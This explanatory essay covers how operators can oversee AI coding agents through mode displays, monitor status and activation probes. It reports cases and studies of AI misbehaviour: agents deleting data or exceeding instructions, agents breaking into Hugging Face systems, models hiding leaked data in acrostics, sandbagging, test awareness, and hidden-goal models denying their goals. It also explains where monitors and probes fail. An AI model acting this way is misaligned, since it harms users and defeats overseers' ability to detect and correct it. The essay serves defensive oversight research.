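Operators judge what an agent may do from several sources, including settings, typed instructions and the agent's past behaviour. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) used public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to reconstruct 30 episodes in which that judgement could have gone wrong. In 17 of them, a control existed and worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. Only three involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. Nobody reported noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after the damage. Yan worked alone and chose well-documented cases, so these numbers do not show how common each problem is.

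In one of the 17, a Claude Code user had put safety rules in a subfolder, which the product supports, but the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files through shell commands instead, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. In a separate episode, a user told an agent to delete only old files and to show a list first. This instruction was only a request to the model, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes.

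Anthropic distinguishes permission rules, which Claude Code enforces, from instructions in a prompt, which only shape what the model tries to do. The two look alike to someone typing them into the same window. Seven of the 20 pilots in the simulator made a related mistake when they entered a new target, such as an altitude, without engaging a mode that would act on it. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to a human colleague, who would understand that the pilot wanted to reach the target.

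The difference between an instruction and a permission rule matters more when an agent's context is compacted, because compaction can remove the instruction but leaves the permission rule in place. Salle and colleagues measured this loss by having agents rebuild programs from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original's code. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the summary after the first compaction, and about two after the tenth. The GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run when the trigger was set at 160,000 tokens, but at 380,000 tokens most models averaged two or fewer.

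The quality of the work showed little sign of the problem. For the two models that could hold a million tokens and compacted often enough to compare, scores barely changed with the threshold. Salle and colleagues also cite a much worse result from Wang and colleagues, in whose broader tests only about 17% of users' constraints survived. Those tests mostly used open models with shorter contexts and forced compaction by cutting sessions off at 100,000 tokens.

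An agent can also stop following an instruction that is still in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) attributes the loss of safety rules to summaries that delete them, but it cites Gamage, who found that agents increasingly break prohibitions as a conversation grows and blamed diluted attention. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who test computer systems for security weaknesses, including 159 who use language models for it. Among the 60 who mostly hand over whole goals, 26 (43.3%) named straying beyond the agreed scope or safety boundaries as one of their most frequent problems. In the groups that delegate less, the share was between 5.6% and 25.9%. The respondents chose their own ways of working, so greater delegation may not explain the whole difference. One of the 60 described both deleted and ignored instructions, saying, in the researchers' paraphrase,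 that boundaries may be lost when the context is compressed and that the model may not consistently follow them even when they remain.

A second model that checks the agent's actions may not solve this, because it can lose an instruction at the same time as the agent. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But it rereads the instruction from the transcript at every check, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the instruction.

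The software should therefore keep the operator's exact words outside the context and check every new summary against them. Wang and colleagues built a similar tool that extracts constraints and stores them separately from the summary. If a summary omits the billing instruction, the display can show "Billing instruction missing from summary; no rule enforces it", and the developer can restate the instruction or, better, add a rule that forbids changes to the folder. Such rules apply in every Claude Code mode, even bypass. They still need testing, because software can list a rule without applying it. One Gemini CLI user had 14 such rules, all listed as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice.

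### What the mode indicator should contain

A mode indicator needs five pieces of information. Three address the problems that Degani and colleagues identified. The fourth is why the mode last changed, since Sarter and Woods note that pilots also ask how they got into a mode. The fifth, whether software enforces a limit, is included because of the failures that Yan collected. The examples in the table are for the developer with the billing folder.

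| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Accept edits | Believing that the agent is still planning |
| What it permits | Can edit, move and delete files in this project without asking, including the billing folder | Assuming that "edits" excludes deletion |
| Last change | 14:02, when you approved the plan | Missing a change that came with another choice |
| What comes next | Context summary due in about 40 minutes | Leaving for an hour in the belief that nothing will change |
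| Enforcement | Project limits: software. "Stay out of billing": written instruction only | Relying on a request as if it were a lock |

The software already has most of this information. Codex, for example, can record whether each approval came from the user or from the configuration, though OpenAI leaves the export of these records off by default. "What comes next" is the hardest field to fill, because the next change may depend on events that haven't happened yet. The display can still state the condition, such as "The agent will start asking you after one more blocked action", which is more useful than a guess about when that will happen.

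The enforcement field must not rely on what the agent says about itself. If the display includes a promise such as "I will not touch billing", it should label the promise as the agent's statement.

Changes need more prominence than steady states. US aviation guidance, quoted by Rosenkrans, suggests boxing or flashing a newly engaged mode for around 10 seconds. A developer in a meeting would miss that signal, and the Boeing figures suggest that even people at the controls often do. An agent's display can keep the change marked until the operator has seen it.

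The software can ask the operator for consent before any change that widens the agent's authority. Sarter and Woods considered requiring everyone's consent to every input, but thought this would defeat the purpose of sharing the work with automation. Asking only about changes that widen authority keeps the number of requests down and still lets the agent move to a stricter mode by itself.

### Whether anyone is watching

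Operators also need to know whether a safety monitor is watching the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The central part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents began only after an alert about unusual account activity on 19 July.

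OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had focused them on internal coding and much less on research work such as these tests, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI writes that its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach, if it had been running.

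This is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what had happened. OpenAI has also expanded the system since July and, during the investigation, improved its monitor's ability to detect these particular behaviours, so the July system might have given less warning. Even so, a monitor can only page someone about work it covers.

A screen with no alerts looks the same whether the monitor has found nothing or isn't running. The display should therefore show the monitor's status in words, such as "Running, last check 20 seconds ago", "Off for this task" or "Not responding since 14:05". A crashed monitor cannot report its own failure, so other software has to check for a regular signal from it and warn the operator when the signal stops. If the monitor sends a signal every 30 seconds and the warning appears after three missed signals, the operator learns of the failure after about 90 seconds.

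That may be soon enough to pause a long investigation, but the agent in the PocketOS incident deleted a database in nine seconds. Dangerous actions should wait for a verdict. Claude Code and Codex both hold the actions they send to a reviewing model, and don't run them if the review times out.

"Monitor running" also doesn't show how much the monitor covers. Codex's automatic reviewer examines only actions that would otherwise need approval, and Claude Code's classifier skips most reads and edits in the project folder. If an agent takes 400 actions and the reviewer examines 60, skipping the other 340 may be reasonable, since many will be harmless reads. Showing "60 of 400 actions reviewed" keeps the operator from assuming that all of them were checked.

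The operator should also know what happens after an alert. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. It expects the teams it pages to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if both targets are met, an agent could continue for an hour after detection. That delay would have been acceptable with more than a day's warning, as in OpenAI's estimate for July. For an agent that can delete live data, the display should make clear that the monitor alerts people but does not block the action.

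## Turning activations into a reading

Software can supply the agent's mode, permissions and monitor status, but not whether the agent is uncertain, has recognised a test or intends to mislead its operator. A designer has to infer those states from the agent's actions, written reasoning or activations.

Suppose the coding agent changes a test file and a failing test then passes. The action log contains the edit, but the agent could have made it either to correct a faulty test or to get a pass without fixing the code. The agent's written reasoning may explain the edit, if it includes the reason. A probe could give a reading before the edit, if somebody had already built one for this kind of shortcut.

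| Source | Cost | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Little to record, more if a second model reviews them | When the agent proposes a command | The reason for an action, when a mistake and a deliberate act look the same |
| Written reasoning | The agent produces it anyway, but a reviewing model as capable as the agent could double the running cost | Usually before the action | Whatever the agent leaves out or writes illegibly |
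| Activations | Very little to compute, but each probe takes work to build and check | At every token, even before a reply starts | States that nobody has built a probe for, and cases unlike the training examples |

The estimate of a doubled cost comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models used for comparison, because they reuse activations the network has already computed.

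Access can matter more than cost, because reading activations requires running the model or getting the reading from the company that does. A developer who rents a commercial agent therefore usually depends on its provider. Even the agent's written reasoning may be unavailable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research could not read the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 instead.

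### What written reasoning adds to actions

OpenAI tested how much worse a monitor performs without the written reasoning. Astra performed tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer, which steps it had used on a maths problem, and whether it had tried to game the grading of a coding task. One version of the monitor was given only the written reasoning, another only the actions and outputs, and a third everything.

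In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that gets 80% of each right scores 0.64, while one that flags everything scores zero. Both versions with access to the reasoning scored substantially higher than the version with actions alone.

The size of the advantage depends on the misbehaviour. OpenAI expects many highly destructive acts to be detectable from a model's actions alone. But a model that deliberately underperforms on a test acts like one that lacks the ability, and only its reasoning might reveal the difference.

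Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but not in every task. In some tasks, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that appeared unrelated to the change. Astra can also complete harder tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

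Astra's actions were more revealing than Sol's, though not always for a reassuring reason. In one exercise, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in encoded comments that were easy to spot.

A better monitor does little to recover missing information. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models whose training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Some of these models cut their reasoning to uninformative phrases. Replacing the monitor GPT-4.1-mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised two versions of the g-mean² score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies three obstacles to monitoring a model's reasoning, which may be illegible, encoded or never written down.

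Final answers can leave out even more than the reasoning does. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examined small models that run their activations through the same layers repeatedly. In several examples with more passes, the reasoning still mentioned the cue that had influenced the answer, but the final answer no longer did. Activations might help when neither the answer nor the reasoning contains the evidence. OpenAI is investigating them as one alternative.

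### Building a trait score

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built readings for six chatbot traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model they could run themselves.

The researchers began by making the model behave in opposite ways. For each trait, another model wrote five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour. In one empathy pair, the first prompt asks for compassion and genuine care, and the second asks for detachment and a focus on facts. The same model wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. The researchers ran every question under all ten prompts to get 400 responses, and a judging model rated how strongly each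 expressed the trait. They discarded any response that did not match its prompt.

This did not work at first for toxicity and sycophancy, partly because Llama refused some requests and the judge misclassified subtle cases. The researchers switched to a stronger judge and generated five responses for each combination instead of one.

They then averaged the activations over each response, and averaged the results separately for the empathetic and unempathetic groups. Subtracting the unempathetic average from the empathetic one removes much of what the groups share, such as the topics of the questions, and gives a vector, v, that points from unempathetic to empathetic.

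The real vector has thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the empathetic average is (3, 1, 1) and the unempathetic average is (1, 0, −1), then v = (2, 1, 2). The score for a new activation a is

s = (a·v) / ||v||²

where a·v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and ||v||² is the sum of the squares of v. If a = (1, 2, 1):

- a·v = (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 6
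- ||v||² = 2² + 1² + 2² = 9
- s = 6/9 = 0.67

Dividing by ||v||² expresses the score as a multiple of the gap between the two groups. In this example, the unempathetic average scores 0 and the empathetic average scores 1, so the new activation lies two-thirds of the way from the first to the second.

Real averages rarely fall exactly on 0 and 1. Adding the same numbers to every activation would shift all the scores without changing v. Karny and colleagues' display labels positive scores "empathetic" and negative ones "unempathetic", so such a shift can change the labels. In the example, the halfway point is 0.5, so the display would label an activation that scores 0.2 "empathetic" even though it is much closer to the unempathetic average. A designer who copies the method should check where zero falls relative to the two averages.

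### Choosing the token and the layer

The researchers take a reading from the last token before the model's reply. By then the network has processed the whole conversation, and the reading is available before the reply begins. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the last token before each new step, usually just after a tool has returned its result. A display could then update before the agent writes its next command.

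The vector comes from whole responses, but the score comes from a single token before the response, so the score might not have tracked the trait. To check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write system prompts for ten levels of each trait, with ten prompts per level, and computed scores for 20 questions under each prompt. They compared the scores with the requested levels at every layer. Layer 11 gave the best fit, with a straight line accounting for at least 90% of the variation for every trait (R² ≥ 0.90). This test did not compare the scores with the model's subsequent behavior.

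Other models may need a layer other than 11. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined many open models for awareness of being tested. The best layer was 16 of 47 in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B and 46 in the base version. Anyone who replaces or retrains the agent's model has to choose the layer again.

### Putting scores on a common scale

A raw score of 0.5 could be extreme for toxicity but ordinary for empathy. To make the traits comparable, Karny and colleagues wrote prompts to push each trait as far as possible in both directions. They simulated 12-turn conversations, each in ten random orders, and recorded the highest and lowest scores. They divide a positive score by the highest and a negative score by the lowest, and cap the result at 1.

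If the observed range for empathy is −0.2 to 1.0, the score of 0.67 becomes 0.67/1.0 = 0.67 on the "empathetic" side. A raw score of −0.1 becomes −0.1/−0.2 = 0.5 on the "unempathetic" side. A small movement can therefore look large when the range on that side is narrow.

Another common method maps the whole range onto a single scale from 0 to 1. The same score then becomes (0.67 + 0.2)/(1.0 + 0.2) = 0.72, and a raw score of zero becomes 0.17. The activation is identical in both cases, so a display should never compare readings rescaled in different ways. The cap also hides how far a score has gone beyond the observed range, which may happen just when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

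### Training a probe instead

A trained linear probe also multiplies the activations by a set of weights and adds up the results, but it learns the weights from labelled examples instead of calculating them from two averages. The usual training method is logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. In the worked example, the second number contributes 2 of the 6 points in a·v. If that number varies widely for reasons unrelated to empathy, a trained probe can learn to give it less weight.

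*Neural Transparency* prefers vectors because trained probes need extensive data and a separate training stage. But probes don't always need much more data than vectors. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built their deception probes from only 306 true statements, each used once with a prompt calling the assistant honest and once with a prompt calling it deceptive. They cut the last five words of each statement, so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely, and fitted the probes only to the assistant's words. Including the prompt would have let the probes succeed by detecting the word "deceptive".

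Bajwa and Poesio compared trained probes with difference vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Karny and colleagues used. Logistic regression probes were better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but the difference vector was better at detecting sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio attribute part of this reversal to the data. A designer with labelled examples should therefore try both, since calculating the difference vector takes almost no extra work.

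### Combining scores over a long run

A probe can score every token, and an agent may read or write hundreds of thousands of them. The display needs to combine those scores into something an operator can use.

Suppose a run has 10,000 tokens, and a deceptive passage of 20 consecutive tokens scores 1 while everything else scores 0. In a second run, a single token scores 1 by accident. The moving average in the table gives half its weight to the newest token and half to the previous average.

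| Method | Deceptive passage | Stray token | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.002 | 0.0001 | Anything brief |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | Whether the high score lasted |
| Highest moving average | About 1 | 0.5 | Whether a high score lasted more than a few tokens |
| Highest mean of any 10 tokens in a row | 1 | 0.1 | Small changes that build up over hours |

Kramár and colleagues found how serious these differences can be when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones, in which several repositories of ordinary code might surround a harmful request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

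| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, learned weighting of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest weighted mean of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean fails on long prompts because a short request barely changes it. The maximum causes more false alarms as prompts get longer, because each extra token is another chance for an accidental high score. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, about 1% of 10,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts would set off a false alarm. One probe that added up 20 separate maxima caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of the harmless long prompts.

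Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues chose the 10-token version for further experiments, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini in production. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, so it is far from secure against a determined attacker.

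Kramár and colleagues also tested a probe that passes uncertain cases to a language model. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below a lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper one, and sends the cases in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination of probe and Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's running cost. On an operator's display, a score in the middle range could start a closer automatic check before the system interrupts anyone.

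These probes examine what users send to the model. For an agent's own output, the best way to combine scores depends on the state being measured. A false statement may take up only a few tokens, so a short window suits deception. Drift in character builds up over many steps, so a maximum could miss it. Karny and colleagues plot one point for each turn instead of combining their scores, so the user can see a gradual change. If a display does use a maximum, it should show when the peak occurred, because otherwise a high score at 9:00 will still look like a current problem at noon.

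### What researchers have read from activations

Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold, so an operator can't use it alone to predict how many false alarms to expect.

For deception, Bajwa and Poesio built on a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Goldowsky-Dill's team tested the probes on kinds of deception that were not in the training data, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately failing safety tests. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive replies from unrelated conversations. Its error rate may still be too high for an alarm, because deception may be rare in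 practice.

Awareness of high stakes means that the activations differ between situations with serious consequences, such as someone asking for investment advice, and trivial ones. According to Bajwa and Poesio, a 2025 probe by McKenzie and colleagues performed about as well as language models trained specially for the task, with up to a million times less computing. Operators could use such a reading to help decide which of an agent's actions to check more closely, but a wrong reading could let a dangerous action through.

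Karny and colleagues report an encouraging fit for sycophancy, with an R² of at least 0.90 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bajwa and Poesio tested the same model on Vennemeyer and colleagues' examples, in which a professor states a belief and the assistant replies. In 29% of the honest examples, the professor is right and the assistant agrees, so a probe that only detects agreement would mistake these for sycophancy.

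Probes for a model's awareness of being tested vary widely in performance. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), six probes on one large model had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829, compared with 0.517 for random control probes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports a best AUROC of 0.718 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.810 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B. Both scores come from the model's best layer, and Gemma's average across all layers was only 0.51. Picking the best of 47 scores tends to overstate how well a probe works unless somebody confirms the choice on fresh examples.

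*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addressed the harder task of predicting when a model would produce a marker linked to unspoken awareness of a test. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, using activations from just before the model began its reasoning. Another probe reached 0.931 on one benchmark but fell below chance on a different one, so an operator who saw only the higher score would trust that probe far too much.

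Sometimes the written reasoning reveals the same state. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning effort. But a probe may not agree with the text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe scores with a judge's ratings of what six models wrote. Within a fixed set of prompts, the scores and ratings shared less than 0.04 nats of information at every layer, while the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides 0.69 nats. A display should therefore label the two separately, as "test awareness in activations" and "test awareness in written reasoning", so that operators don't treat one as confirmation of the other.

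To show an operator how sure an agent is, a classifier would need training examples labeled with the model's own confidence. Labels for whether a statement is true would be the wrong target, because an agent may be confident about something false or unsure about something true. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations in 2023 to predict whether a statement is true, but Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such classifiers can fail when a statement contains a negation.

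Probes can also read what a model represents about its user. In 2024, Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that used linear probes to show a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let users change those estimates. It helped participants expose biased behaviour. The developer could not use any of these four attributes to check whether the model represents a deletion as approved.

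### Describing activations in words

A probe detects only the property its builder chose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so an operator could ask a question nobody anticipated, such as "Does the agent expect this command to delete live data?" *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual version as a fine-tuned copy of the model being examined.

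In *Activation Oracles* (2025), software collects activations from one layer of the original model and writes a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a question and one placeholder token for each activation. As the oracle processes the prompt, the software scales the activations to a consistent size and inserts them at the placeholders. The oracle then answers the question in ordinary language. Oracles have recovered information about conversations unlike their training data, and secrets that researchers had trained into a model.

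Other methods do not need a question. A natural language autoencoder learns to describe an activation in text that another model can use to reconstruct it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared one with a released oracle that received a single general request. Monitors who read the oracle's answers were somewhat worse at picking the true account of what the model was processing than monitors who read the autoencoder's descriptions. They were also no better at judging whether the model had followed a hint. The two methods shared only a minority of their concepts when describing the same activation, so an operator could get a different description depending on which one the designer installed.

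Oracle Lens, another method of this kind, turns one activation into short phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tested a public version for Qwen3.6-27B. The full system can turn its phrases back into a direction in the activations, which gives some indication of how much they left out.

An oracle's description can be fluent but false. It may also omit a concept that is present in the activations, so a description with no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that an oracle's wrong answers are hard to diagnose because the same model reads the activation and composes the answer. The paper instead uses one model to turn the activation into text without knowing the question, and another to answer the question from that text alone. After further training, this approach outperformed the strongest method it was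 compared with. It also produces an intermediate text that a person can inspect.

Descriptions are less suitable than scores for a permanent indicator. They take longer to produce, their wording can change even when the state has not, and an operator with 20 agents has no time to read a paragraph about each. They would be more useful after a probe gives a high reading, when someone investigating the agent needs to know what else its activations might contain.

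## Checking that a reading means what its label says

A reading can be accurate about something other than what its label names. Two accidents involving much simpler instruments show how.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A control room light, which the plant had installed after the valve stuck open a year earlier, appeared to show that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the light showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close. The light added to the operators' confusion.

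On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and within a minute the pilots had put the aircraft on course for a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depends on the measured angle of the airflow, which the computers discard when the measured speed is below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurement became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice he apparently responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning. Every valid angle measurement from then until the crash was 35 degrees or more, far into a stall.

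The light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve, which was only a proxy for the valve's position. The stall warning measured the right thing, but it went silent outside its valid range, just as it did when the aircraft was safe. A designer therefore has to check whether each reading from an AI agent measures the state itself or a proxy, and where the reading stops being valid.

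### What a "deception" probe may be detecting

A probe can detect something other than the property its builder intended. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a baseline deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also marked a truthful reply in a scenario about Boeing as deceptive, while a probe trained on outright lies correctly marked it as honest. Some test scenarios give the model a role, such as company spokesperson, in which a lie would be the expected answer. The paper suggests that the baseline probe may register telling the truth in such a role as deception. If so, an operator whose agent drafts press releases could get warnings about honest ones.

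Role-play also casts doubt on the tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a deceptive character without intending to mislead anyone. When asked directly, all the models except Gemma rated most parts of MASK, a benchmark that measures lying, as much less plausible system prompts than a control set. A low probe reading on such an example could mean that the probe missed a lie, or that the reading was correct because the model was only playing a role.

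Researchers train many probes on models they have told to lie, but an operator worries about an agent that lies without being told. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares these two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. Some prompts instructed the model to invent something, leave something out or be honest. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a judging model labelled the replies. The table shows the share of each kind of reply that the probes classified correctly.

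| Probe trained on | Tested on | Fabrications | Omissions | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instructed deception | Unprompted | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |
| Unprompted deception | Unprompted | 93% | 77% | 95% |
| Unprompted deception | Instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |

The probe trained on instructed deception made no errors on that kind of example but missed most of the cases an operator would care about. A simpler version that only had to separate honest from deceptive replies did much better, with 89% balanced accuracy on unprompted deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained on that kind of deception. The worst failure therefore occurred with the finer labels. Luikham tested only one model. The judge agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings.

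Luikham's results also suggest that a deception indicator may be almost uninformative until the agent starts writing, which would be a problem for a display that updates just before the agent acts. A probe for unprompted deception was right 53% of the time at the last token before the reply, where guessing would give 50%, and 93% of the time over the tokens of the reply itself.

More varied training data may help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, labelled by whether the assistant says something it has reason to believe is false. They trained four types of probe on these transcripts and tested them on 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China are known to answer falsely. Nobody had told the models to lie, yet all four types had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

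### Matched controls

A researcher can test whether a probe detects a lie or only the context around it by changing whether the statement is true and keeping everything else the same. Much of Hollinsworth and colleagues' data works this way. The assistant first answers a question honestly or deceptively, and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and the truth after an honest one, and "no" is the reverse, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting the word "yes" alone or the earlier lie alone.

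A designer could build the same kind of test for the developer's coding agent. The agent edits a file in the billing folder in half the runs and leaves the folder alone in the other half. Within each half, half the reports say "I changed nothing in billing" and half say the agent made a change there. A probe that responds to the word "billing", or to the edit itself, will do no better than chance at telling false reports from true ones. The designer could check this claim against the action log without a probe, so the probe is useful only if it also works on claims that no log covers, such as "I could not find a proper fix."

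Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two such models denied the same goal, but only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so no one could tell from the text which denial was false. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Across eight models with hidden goals, the trained probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. This shows that the activations contained information about whether the model had told the truth, but it doesn't show that a probe is the best way to get it. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They asked the model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities it assigned to an admission and a denial, which gave an AUROC of 0.913. A designer should try a simple method like this before training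 a probe.

### Finding where a reading stops being valid

One of the eight models steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt identified them as enterprise customers. With those customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal, at a 2% false alarm rate. When the prompt identified the customer as a free user, the model also denied having the goal, and the probe flagged 2% of those denials, no more than its false alarm rate.

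Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, which in some sense believes its denial. If so, the probe correctly read what the model represented at that moment, but the operator would want to know what the model will do with the next customer. The reading could defensibly be labeled "No deception detected", but not "No hidden goal", because the model still has one.

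Kramár and colleagues tested the limits of their Gemini probes by measuring nine error rates separately. Four were false alarm rates, for short harmless prompts, short and multi-turn prompts that resembled attacks, and long samples of ordinary traffic. The other five were rates of missed attacks, for short, multi-turn and long attacks, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and attacks that an automated system had rewritten to avoid detection. The training data contained no long prompts, jailbreaks or rewritten attacks, and the researchers set the alarm thresholds on different data from the final tests. One probe missed almost every long attack, which a single average could have hidden.

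The equivalent for an agent is a set of complete runs on real tools. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 700 runs from SHADE-Arena and 3,140 from BashArena, two collections of tasks in which some agents also have a secret assignment, such as sabotage. A judging model marked the step at which each agent began its secret task. After every tool call, the software added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and subtracted the probe's score for one answer from its score for the other. The subtraction cancels the effect of anything in the context that raises both scores equally.

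The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, slightly ahead of the best language models that monitored the actions alone (0.977 and 0.976). These results are much closer to an operator's situation than a test on single chat replies, but three details limit what they promise:

- The agents had instructions to pursue the secret task, so the tests do not cover an agent that turns to sabotage by itself.
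- On the long BashArena runs, a general question caused too many false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task.
- They set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate using the harmless steps from the same test. On a new task, the same threshold could give a different rate.

Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. If an agent hands work to a smaller subagent, a reading tested only on the larger model may not be valid on the subagent.

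### Does the direction affect behaviour?

A direction in the activations can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it. To test whether it contributes, researchers add or subtract the direction while the model runs (steering) or remove it (ablation). If the direction contributes, the behaviour should change more than it does when they push the activations just as far in a random direction.

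Comparing a direction with random ones can greatly change how a result is interpreted. Luikham took scenarios in which the model had made something up without being told to, and subtracted a direction for fabrication. A direction derived from unprompted deception made 86% of the replies honest, and one derived from instructed deception made 97% honest. But random directions made 35% honest on average, so any change of that size might have removed over a third of the fabrications. The number of scenarios was small, but the gap between the random directions and the other two is wide.

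The best-known example on a commercial model concerns awareness of being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, describes how Anthropic's alignment tests stopped working on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model recognised them. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, and said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Researchers then subtracted directions that they thought represented this suspicion. The model voiced suspicion less often, and with some of the directions subtracted it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Subtracting random directions had neither effect. This is good evidence that the chosen directions played some part in the model's behaviour.

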